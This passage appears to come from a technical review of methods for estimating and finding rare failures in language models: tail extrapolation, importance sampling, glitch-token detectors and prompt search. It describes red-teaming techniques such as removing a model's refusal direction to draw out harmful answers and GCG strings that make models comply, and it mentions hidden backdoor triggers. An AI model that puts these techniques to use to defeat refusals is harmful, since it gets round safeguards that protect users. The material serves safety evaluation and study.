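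Part of the reason is how the method fits its line. Ordinary least squares treats the scores as exact and the shares as noisy, but the shares are fixed by rank and the scores vary from one test set to the next. Random scatter in the scores makes the line too shallow, so it reaches the share 1/n at too high a score. This is consistent with what Jones and colleagues had noticed about their own forecasts, which were too high more often than too low and got worse the further they extrapolated. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, though it might lead a developer to delay a harmless release.

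A curved tail adds another error. If high scores thin out faster than the straight line predicts, the forecast overshoots even more. If they thin out more slowly, the two errors partly cancel. To see what real tails look like, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used 5,000 conversations to make forecasts for 50,000 on several measures, including the reply's length, its toxicity, and the probability that a small model would begin a reply with an offensive word.

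The average forecast was too high for all of these measures, probably because they have a ceiling. A toxicity score can't go above 1, for example, but a straight-line forecast can. For one other measure, the total improbability of a whole reply, the average forecast was too low. Forecasts on real data therefore often err on the safe side, but not always. Length and toxicity are also only loose stand-ins for the failures that worry developers.

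### When the tests miss a whole kind of failure

The dangerous error arises when queries come in two kinds. Suppose a small share ε of queries belongs to a rare kind with much higher failure scores than the rest. The chance that m tests contain none of them while n later queries contain at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

If ε, the share of queries that are of the rare kind, is one in ten million, there is a 99.9 percent chance that 10,000 tests include no rare query while a billion later queries include at least one. The fitted line then describes only the common queries. Its forecast may be excellent for those, but the overall forecast will be too low by however much the worst rare query exceeds the worst common one.

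Schwarzer and Niekum point out that correcting the forecast afterwards can't solve this. Two models might have the same ten highest test scores, and so the same forecast, while only one has a serious failure outside the test. Any formula that uses only the forecast would give both models the same correction. If a few rare queries get into the test, the forecast becomes unstable, because the line depends heavily on how many there are.

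### Training a model to fail predictably

Their proposal is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They take a pool of tasks, split it at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the small set and compare it with the real scores in the large one. The *forecastability loss* is

L = Σⱼ wⱼ · (Q̂ⱼ − Yⱼ)²

where Yⱼ is the j-th highest score in the deployment set, Q̂ⱼ is the forecast for it, and the weights wⱼ make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. The sum covers only scores beyond the range of the test set. Training adjusts the model to reduce L.

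On its own, this training often makes a model more predictable by making it worse. The forecasts start out too high, and training can make them accurate by making the model fail more often. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore discard any part of a training step that would increase the risk on a task. They also draw a new random split at every step, because with a fixed split the model learned to raise its scores on the particular tasks in the test set.

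They first tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. They gave the model a one-word password, told it never to reveal the password, and defined risk as the probability that its next token would be the password. For each password, they had 1,864 moderately difficult attempts to extract it and 6 much stronger ones produced by an optimisation program. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the 6, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained about three.

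Training with the forecastability loss cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. Training the model directly not to leak the password cut that error less than 20-fold, even with a later correction to the forecast. Both methods made leaks extremely unlikely, but the forecastability loss changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts far less.

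In the second experiment, a small program had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 1 in 650 was full of them. Risk was measured as regret, the gap between the program's expected score and the best possible score on that grid. Training with the forecastability loss reduced the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, while training directly on regret reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The squared forecast error fell by similar amounts, 14-fold and 15-fold respectively. After a simple correction to the forecasts, it fell 52-fold with the forecastability loss and 26-fold with direct training.

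These experiments are small, and the result for language models may not carry over to larger models. When Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the password game with an 8-billion-parameter model, squared error improved only 1.44-fold, with a standard error of 0.24 over three runs. The larger model's failures were easier to forecast to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

A more basic limitation is that the training pool already contained the rare kind of failure. The held-out passwords were new, but the strong attacks on them came from the same optimisation program as the attacks in training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to handle a known kind of rare attack in new cases. A developer who knows about that kind of attack could also just add more of it to the test set. If nobody has thought of a kind of failure, developers have no examples of it to put in the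 training pool.

### Why a smooth tail gives no warning of a glitch token

Queries containing glitch tokens are one kind that a test sample can miss. Suppose a developer asks a model to copy 1,000 ordinary strings, and the highest chance of failure on any of them is 10⁻²⁰ and the tenth highest is 10⁻²⁴. Extending the line to a billion queries gives a forecast that the worst query has about a 1 in 5 million chance of failure. But if one query in ten million contains a glitch token, about 100 of the billion do, and the model fails on nearly all of those.

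The ten highest scores don't reflect this, because the model looks up a separate embedding for the glitch token and none of the 1,000 tests included that token. The failure also doesn't develop gradually as queries become more like one that fails, because a query either contains the token or doesn't. More ordinary tests would improve the forecast for ordinary strings, but not for strings containing the glitch token. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million randomly drawn queries to have a 95 percent chance of including the token at least once.

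Letting a language model write the test queries, as Jones and colleagues did, may make the problem worse. Models almost never write under-trained tokens, so if the model writing the tests shares a vocabulary and training text with the model being tested, even a very large test set will leave out the tokens that cause failures. Users can still enter those tokens when they paste in strings from log files and web pages.

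However, GPT-5 got some rare Chinese tokens right part of the time, so a test of only rare tokens might well show a gradual tail that a developer could extrapolate. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Schwarzer and Niekum tried such a test.

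## Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The chatbot that invents a threat in one out of a million summaries of a standard email poses a different problem from glitch tokens, because its developer already has the input. The developer still has to estimate the probability of a threat from samples, because a model can word a threat in countless ways and a single pass gives the probability of only one wording.

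Plain sampling makes this expensive. If the true probability is p and the developer draws n samples, the typical relative error of the observed rate is about

1 / √(n · p)

when p is small. An error of 10 percent requires n · p to be 100, meaning that the developer has to see about 100 threats. At one in a million, that takes 100 million summaries of a single email.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the samples from an altered model that produces the bad output more often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model writes the answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 otherwise. After n answers from the altered model, the estimate is

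(1/n) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

Each answer has weight P/Q, so a bad answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as one thousandth of an answer.

Suppose the original model writes a threat only if it makes two unlikely choices in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The altered model makes each of these choices half the time and is otherwise identical. A quarter of its summaries contain a threat, and each threat has the weight

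(1/1,000 × 1/1,000) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 4 in a million

Among 300 summaries from the altered model, about 75 contain a threat, so the estimate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. The estimate's typical error is 10 percent. Matching that accuracy by sampling from the original model would have taken 100 million summaries.

The method becomes unreliable when the altered model rarely writes some of the bad answers that the original would. Suppose the original reaches a threat by two routes, each with a probability of one in two million. The altered model takes the first route a quarter of the time but the second only once in 10,000 summaries. In 97 percent of tests with 300 summaries, the second route never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In most of the other tests it appears once, with such a large weight that the estimate is about 17 times the true value. The average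 over many tests is correct, but a developer who runs one test will probably get an estimate that looks stable and is too low.

Long answers make this worse because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model is 5 percent more likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000.

### The first comparison, with single tokens

Wu and Hilton started this line of work on language models in 2024 with a simpler problem. The behaviour was a single output token, and at temperature 0 only the inputs were rare. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and Python code that ends in a colon.

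For each family and model, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each token ranked first. They then tested their methods on up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 model runs per token, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. One shifts the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The other uses a random walk that replaces one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

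*Activation extrapolation* records the model's internal states on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output. It can therefore give an estimate even when no input that produces the target has been found. The better of the two versions tested splits each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The calculation is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

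Wu and Hilton report the squared error of the logarithm of each estimate. The figures below are their averages, converted to a typical factor by which the estimates are off.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined states | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, tokens shifted separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
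| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The first row shows roughly what plain sampling would achieve. Importance sampling did best at every model size, but its best result on the largest model was still typically off by a factor of five.

These figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero, which importance sampling often gave for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them.

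Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching for a rare input is sometimes hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random immediately gives its probability. Their version of the method is still far from this ideal. With many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, probably because it assumes independence.

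Parulekar and Liu replace that assumption with a method called splitting, which breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of cases pass each of six stages, the event has a one in a million probability, but each stage is easy to measure. At every stage, their method discards the internal states furthest from producing the target, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining states could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer overestimates.

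### Harmful answers from steered models

Whole answers matter more in practice than single tokens, because a developer could block a single forbidden token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five openly available chat models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, give harmful answers to 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully and Olmo 3 7B answered 0.3 percent harmfully. Over 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Olmo to 17.9 percent.

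The automatic judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was generally lower than that, though it could differ between models.

Angell and colleagues made harmful answers common by steering the model, which means changing its internal state while it writes. They took the difference between the average internal states for harmful and harmless requests as a "refusal direction", and partly removed it. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the model less like the original, which increases the spread of the weights.

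They limited this problem in two ways. They blended the altered model's probabilities with the original's, so that the altered model could write anything the original could. They could also steer only the first few tokens and let the original model finish the answer. Every later token then has a ratio of exactly 1, so the weight stops growing. They chose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

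The researchers checked importance sampling against a plain estimate from 10,000 samples per request. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy, measured by the average log-ratio to this estimate. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The gains extended to flattery and invented facts, which the researchers tested with 20 leading questions each on two of the models. The gains were larger where the behaviour was rarer.

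A check with 10,000 samples can't accurately test probabilities below one in 10,000. Even at one in 1,000, it would find only about ten harmful answers, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain estimate was zero. Their method estimated a 5 in a trillion probability of a harmful answer to one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is right to within a factor of 1,000.

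These estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a request. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round refusals. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19 percent for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" Plain sampling confirmed that such differences were real, although picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates them. With 100 samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11 percent of a set of original requests and to 61 percent of their worst rewrites. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when a user asks the same thing in other words.

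### Rare stories from a small model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that physicists use to study unlikely events in molecules. They applied it to TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They asked how often the model continues a fixed opening about a rhinoceros with text that is unusually hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They also studied continuations to which the model assigns an unusually high or low probability.

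The method starts with one continuation, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If the new version scores higher on the chosen measure, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower by an amount d, it replaces the old one with probability

exp(−b · d)

where b sets the strength of the bias. Repeating this thousands of times, with b gradually increasing, leads to more and more extreme stories. A final calculation combines the samples from all the bias levels and reweights them to recover the original model's probabilities. Because the original model writes every new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the calculation, and the researchers need only the text.

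For comparison, the researchers drew about 4 million continuations directly, using about as many tokens as the biased sampling had. The biased samples reached much rarer stories. The paper's ICML summary mentions properties estimated, from only 8 million generations, to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Direct sampling can't check such numbers, so the researchers measured how much their estimates changed when they doubled the length of the runs. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly their full value, and the researchers conclude that these are probably correct only to an order of magnitude.

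Many of the hardest stories to read were repetitive. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", whose name keeps getting longer until it fills the rest of the text. The model assigned some of these stories a high probability even though nothing like them appears in its training data.

The method needs a score that can rise gradually. A verdict of safe or unsafe doesn't work because every safe answer scores the same, so there is no way to rank safe answers by how close they are to unsafe. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother score instead, such as the number of suspicious words, though the search will work only as well as that score tracks how unsafe an answer is.

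In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also sample only from the original model. Their method resembles splitting because it regularly moves sampling effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks with both small and large models.

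### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a May 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri use two versions of Qwen3 4B, the normal one and one with its refusal direction removed. At each token they mix the two models' scores, giving weight α to the normal model and 1 − α to the altered one. At α = 0 the mixture usually complies with harmful requests. They measure the compliance rate at values of α between 0 and 1, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rates below 50 percent, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the normal model's rate.

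Suppose a mixture complies 10 times out of 100 at α = 0.5 and once out of 100 at α = 0.6. On the line through these two points, the compliance rate falls tenfold with every step of 0.1, so the forecast for the normal model is one in a million. If the second count had been two instead of one, the forecast would have been about 32 in a million. Using more points makes the line more stable, but small counts still have a large effect on it.

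The new method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, or sampled answers, when sorting prompts rather than estimating their probabilities. From 200 harmful requests, Pernice and Aranguri took those that the normal model had refused 100 times out of 100, then checked which of these it answered at least once in 100,000 attempts. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random prompt from the answered group above one from the unanswered group. A method can rank prompts well even if its probabilities are all ten times too high, and the post gives no average error for the probabilities.

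The true groups are also slightly uncertain, because a prompt with a compliance rate of one in 100,000 has a 37 percent chance of being placed in the unanswered group.

The new method also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the altered model without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. It therefore doesn't show which method would do better if both were well tuned. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

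### What the methods need

| Method | Access to the model | What the tester must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Weights | Exact probabilities of the inputs, and one output token |
| Wu and Hilton, activation extrapolation | Internal states and output embeddings | A source of inputs, and one output token |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | A prompt, a judge, and examples for finding a steering direction |
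| Dorman and colleagues | Text only, but the model must continue a partial answer | A prompt and a gradual score |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Token scores at every step | A prompt, a judge, and a less safe version of the model |

An outside researcher with ordinary access to a commercial model could therefore use at most one of these methods. The model's developer could use any of them, and could combine estimates for single prompts with extrapolation across queries.

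These methods all estimate the probability of a behaviour that somebody has already described. A developer who used them to measure how often Claude Opus 5 complies with harmful requests would learn nothing about its tendency to write the user's message itself. A search for a named property can find it in an unexpected form, as with the story about Trurururu, but that search found the story only because endless names happen to score as hard to read. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives some tiny probability to anything a deployed model might receive. Testers would then not have to guess which input causes the failure, but they would still have to define the output they were looking for.

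## Searching for inputs that fail

The difficulty of finding a failing input depends mostly on its length. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 40 billion ordered pairs and 8 quadrillion ordered triples. A computer that tests 1,000 inputs a second would get through the single tokens in under four minutes, the pairs in about 15 months and the triples in about 250,000 years.

Knowing what to look for can greatly shrink the search. Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens form about 16 billion pairs. Jang and colleagues suspected the tokens that contain part of a character, and the model's 1,224 such tokens form only 1.5 million pairs. When the cause of a failure is unknown, the search can't be narrowed this way, so most published detectors test only single tokens.

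### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

Land and Bartolo's detector starts by using only the tokenizer. It converts each token to text, tokenizes that text again, and sets the token aside as unreachable if the result is different. This check found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models. The detector also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because a program can't easily write test prompts that include them.

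The next step ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. For a model with separate input and output embeddings, the detector uses the length of the input embedding, which weight decay shrinks when a token never occurs. For a model with tied embeddings, someone first has to supply a few tokens that are certainly unused. The detector averages their embeddings to get a reference vector r and gives each token i the score

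1 − u(i) · r / (|u(i)| |r|)

which is close to 0 if training has pushed the token in the same direction as the unused ones.

The detector then tests the 2 percent of tokens that look least trained, using three prompts. One shows a device that has already repeated the token about twenty times, one is a question about what the token means, and one is the token repeated over and over. The model writes three tokens in reply to each prompt, and the detector records the highest probability that the tested token had at any point. If this is below 1 percent, the detector confirms the token as under-trained.

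Land and Bartolo checked the 2 percent cut-off on OLMo. They tested 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191 failures. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens, about a fiftieth as many, found 175 of those failures, or 92 percent. The cut-off may be too tight for other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, or 83 percent, so the cut-off probably excluded many more tokens that fail.

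### Looking for clusters

Li, Liu and colleagues noticed in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. Their detector, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It tests a random 5 percent of each cluster and discards the clusters in which no tested token fails. It then builds a new network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until it finds no more clusters to discard, at which point it classifies all the remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

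Across eight models, GlitchHunter averaged 99.4 percent precision (the share of the tokens it reported that were real glitch tokens) and 63.2 percent recall (the share of all glitch tokens that it found). The recall figure is doubtful, because a random half of a vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens, but Li and colleagues report that it contained 39 percent. They may have overestimated the total number of glitch tokens, in which case GlitchHunter's recall would be nearer 80 percent.

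GlitchHunter took an average of about 83 minutes per model, based on the times listed in its paper, although the paper states an average of under 73 minutes. Testing every token took about 365 minutes. A developer who checks a model once before release would do better to test every token, since this misses nothing.

### Following the model's uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the beginning of the answer, and measure the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token,

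H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Computing H for every token would be as slow as testing them all, so the method estimates it. It starts from one token t₀, finds the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, and estimates the entropy of each neighbour t as

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + g · (e(t) − e(t₀))

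where e(t) is the embedding of t and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply. It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and starts again from there. To count as a glitch token, a token has to fail three differently worded repetition prompts.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten models by counting the glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tokens each method picked. Their own method averaged 980, Land and Bartolo's ranking 886, and GlitchHunter only 93. That is hard to reconcile with the GlitchHunter paper, in which Li and colleagues report near-perfect precision. On one Llama 2 chat model, they report about 1,494 correct finds and no false alarms, while Wu and colleagues found 126 glitch tokens among GlitchHunter's first 2,000 picks for the same model. The stricter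 definition explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

Entropy can also miss consistent failures. It is the same whether a model puts 99 percent of its probability on the right word or on a wrong one. A token like " SolidGoldMagikarp", which produced the same wrong word every time, might therefore score no higher than an ordinary word. Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens have higher entropy on average, and their method can still find a confidently wrong token if it lies near uncertain ones.

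*GlitchProber* (2024) describes a detector that tests a small sample of tokens, records the model's internal states for each, and trains a simple classifier on these examples to sort the rest of the vocabulary. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 across five models. Such a classifier flags tokens that resemble the failures in its sample, so it may miss a rare type of failure that the sample left out.

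### Testing everything

Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchQuiz in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* as a test in which a model has to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. In the version they used for *GlitchPatch*, they ran all three tasks on every token in the vocabulary at temperature 0, which takes about 786,000 short questions for a model with 262,144 tokens. The test requires a list of the vocabulary but no access to the model's internals. Because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what a bad embedding looks like, it can find failures that the embedding methods would rank as harmless.

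It has the opposite weakness, flagging a great many tokens. Tang and colleagues report that between 11.86 percent (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50 percent (Mistral 7B) of the vocabulary failed at least one task, compared with the 0.1 to 1 percent that Land and Bartolo usually found. The table compares counts for two model families. The exact versions differ from row to row, so only large differences are meaningful.

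| What counts as a failure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability under 1% on all three prompts (most suspicious 2% only) | 53 | 556 |
| Wu and colleagues: fails three repetition prompts (first 2,000 picks only) | 302 | 1,164 |
| Tang and colleagues: fails to repeat | 3,058 | 11,733 |
| Tang and colleagues: fails to repeat or spell | 4,400 | 16,579 |
| Tang and colleagues: fails any of the three tasks | 6,240 | 22,026 |

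Much of the gap comes from how easily a token can pass. Land and Bartolo pass a token if the model gives it a probability of as little as 1 percent on one of three prompts, even if that prompt has already shown the token twenty times. A model could get such a token wrong in almost every real conversation. Tang and colleagues ask the model for the token once, with no examples, and require an exact match.

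The wording of the prompts alone can change the number of glitch tokens found severalfold. Li and colleagues used the same three tasks as Tang and colleagues, but their prompts included worked examples and the beginning of the answer. Their figures for a Mistral 7B model imply about 1,000 glitch tokens, roughly a sixth of the 6,240 that Tang and colleagues found in a model of the same size and family.

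The number of confirmed tokens depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B, which share a vocabulary. They confirmed only six in AI21's Jamba, and note that its output probabilities are often extremely close to 1. The same 1 percent threshold may therefore be a much easier test for some models than for others.

### Glitches or bad counting?

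Of the tokens that Tang and colleagues flag, 15 to 29 percent fail only the character-counting task. The researchers defend including this task because at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes it, so the failures seem to depend on the token rather than on a general inability to count. But a model that can't count could still have learned the lengths of common words, which would produce much the same pattern of passes and failures.

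The paper's own figures allow a better check, because they cover two pairs of models, each pair sharing a vocabulary. If a failure comes from a badly trained vocabulary entry, a larger model with the same vocabulary should often fail too, but if it comes from weak counting, the larger model should do much better.

| Tokens that the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Change |
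|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails to repeat | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| repeats but fails to spell | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| repeats and spells but fails to count | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

The counting failures more than halve in the larger models, while the repetition failures hardly change. This strongly suggests that most of the counting-only group reflects ordinary weakness at counting letters, and some of the spelling-only group probably reflects the same weakness. The models in each pair may differ in more than size, but the results from the two pairs are very similar.

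Removing both groups would still leave 7 to 10 percent of each vocabulary, and these are probably not all glitches in any useful sense. In the study by Li and colleagues, strings made only of punctuation or other symbols accounted for 80 percent of GPT-3.5's repetition failures and 72 percent of GPT-4's. The examples also include "doesn" (the first part of "doesn't") and an offensive word that GPT-4 deliberately declined to repeat.

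Li and colleagues also counted how often their glitch tokens occur in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Glitch tokens made up more than 2 percent of the tokens in each collection on average, which they take as a sign that the problem is widespread. But most of these tokens probably cause trouble only when someone asks about the string itself. At a rate of 2 percent, a message of 100 tokens would have a nearly nine in ten chance of containing at least one glitch token, and chatbots malfunction far less often than that.

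### When the embeddings are secret

Outside researchers can't rank the embeddings of a commercial model, but they can often guess which strings to try. Land and Bartolo searched the published tokenizer for Claude 2 for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since byte-pair encoding tends to leave such fragments unused. They put suspicious strings in a list of made-up passwords and asked the model to reformat the list without changing anything. Claude 2.1 got some of the strings wrong, but none affected Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokenizer. For OpenAI's models, they used strings from open models with a related vocabulary, and every model older than GPT-4o got many of them wrong.

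Such guesses go out of date. garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, includes a repetition test with a fixed list of strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". A model with a newer vocabulary may split these strings into ordinary pieces and pass without being tested on its own bad tokens. Even when two models share a vocabulary, only some of their bad tokens are the same. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 had 1,070 glitch tokens in common, about a third of all those found in either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had about 65 percent in common.

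### Searching through whole prompts

There are far too many whole prompts to try them all, so the usual approach is to start with one and improve it. A researcher chooses a target output, such as the opening words of an answer the model should refuse to give, and defines a loss

L = −log P(target | prompt)

that falls as the target becomes more likely. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 4 million ways to change one token in a 20-token prompt. A single pass back through the model gives the gradient of L at each position, and this yields an estimate for every one of those changes:

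change in L ≈ g · (e(new) − e(old))

The program tests the most promising changes properly, keeps the best one and repeats.

Wu and colleagues describe three methods of this type. HotFlip tries only the change with the best estimate. AutoPrompt and GCG test many candidates at each step, which makes them slower but less dependent on any one estimate. Wu and colleagues say so many tests are needed because the estimate is accurate only when the new token's embedding is close to the old one's. GCG became known for finding strings that, when added to a harmful request, get a model to comply.

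This kind of search works when a partly correct prompt makes the target slightly more likely, because the program can keep each change that helps and build on it. But suppose a backdoor activates only when five particular tokens appear together. If four correct tokens have no more effect than none, the gradient doesn't indicate which tokens to try, and the program has to guess one combination out of about 3 × 10²⁶.

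The method also tends to find prompts that nobody would type. That hardly matters to an attacker, but a developer who wants to protect ordinary users needs to find failures that occur in readable requests.

### Language models as searchers

A language model can search for failures by writing readable prompts. Transluce, a research organisation, worked on such "investigator agents" in 2025 and used them to look for pathological behaviours in other models. In general, a researcher describes a behaviour in words, the investigator writes a prompt, and the model under test answers it. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer fits the description. Reinforcement learning then makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those that worked. The researcher can describe the behaviour as loosely as "encourages the user to do something dangerous", whereas gradient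 search requires choosing the exact words of the output.

Rare behaviour makes this training difficult, because an investigator that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in a billion answers and another once in ten million. The second is a hundred times better, but a few hundred samples from each will almost certainly show no difference. One remedy is to reward near misses. Let Q be a source of answers that all show the behaviour, perhaps written by another model. Then the elicitation probability p(x) of a prompt x satisfies

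log p(x) ≥ average over answers y from Q of [log P(y | x) − log Q(y)]

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model under test writes y in response to x. The right-hand side uses the same ratio as importance sampling, but nobody has to wait for the model to write a bad answer. If Q contains a single answer, the bound is just the logarithm of that answer's probability, so a prompt that makes it a hundred times more likely earns a clearly higher reward. The price is that the investigator needs the token probabilities of the model under test, which commercial services may not provide.

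An investigator trained this way learns to produce whatever earns reward, which may not be a real failure. It may find prompts whose answers the judge wrongly scores as failures, or it may simply tell the model to behave badly. A model that writes a threat because the prompt asked for one in a story hasn't failed, so the researcher needs a rule for which prompts count as well as which answers do. A human should also read the successful prompts before anyone counts them as failures. Training can also narrow the investigator to the one strategy that works best, so that it stops trying others.

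### When a search finds nothing

Each searcher has blind spots that follow from what the researcher tells it in advance.

| Searcher | What it must be told | An example of what it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | That bad tokens have untrained-looking embeddings | A well-trained token that fails for another reason |
| GlitchHunter | Three tasks, and that bad tokens cluster | An isolated bad token |
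| GlitchMiner | A repetition task, and that failure shows up as uncertainty | A confident wrong answer far from any uncertain one |
| GlitchQuiz | Three tasks | A token that the model can copy, spell and count but misunderstands |
| Gradient-based prompt search | An exact output, and a prompt to start from | A trigger that has no effect until it is complete |
| Investigator agents | A description of the behaviour, and a judge | A behaviour that nobody has described |

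Suppose a tester thinks there is a probability q that a model has a certain kind of failure, and the search would find it with probability r if it were there. After an empty search, the probability that the failure exists is

q(1 − r) / (1 − q · r)

If q is one half and r is 90 percent, this falls to 9 percent. If r is 10 percent, it barely falls, to 47 percent. Testers usually don't know r. They could estimate it by planting failures in a copy of the model and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate would apply only to failures like the ones they planted. For the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, r would be practically zero for any search that relies only on the model's answers.

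A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use either. The rule of three needs a random sample of requests, whereas a search deliberately targets unusual ones. For the same reason, a search that finds a failure doesn't show how often users will run into it.

Testing every token at temperature 0 is a partial exception. If all 200,000 tokens pass a repetition prompt, no single token fails that prompt on that version of the model. Land and Bartolo's test doesn't establish even this, because it skips some tokens.

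## What interpretability can explain and predict

A search can find an input that makes a model fail but may not show why. Researchers use interpretability, the study of the computation inside a model, to look for the reason.

Researchers who look inside a model might explain why it answered "distribute" when given the string " SolidGoldMagikarp". They might work out which other inputs make it fail for the same reason, build an alarm that goes off when a user sends the string, even if nobody had noticed the string before, or prove that no token in the vocabulary makes the model fail in this way. Success with an explanation doesn't imply success with a proof, or vice versa, because an explanation only has to be right about one input, while a proof has to be right about every input it covers.

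Explanations based on untrained embeddings and false attention sinks have held up fairly well. Both faults arise early in the computation, where there is less to analyze. Failures that depend on knowledge stored in a model are harder to explain.

### Why Claude invents some answers

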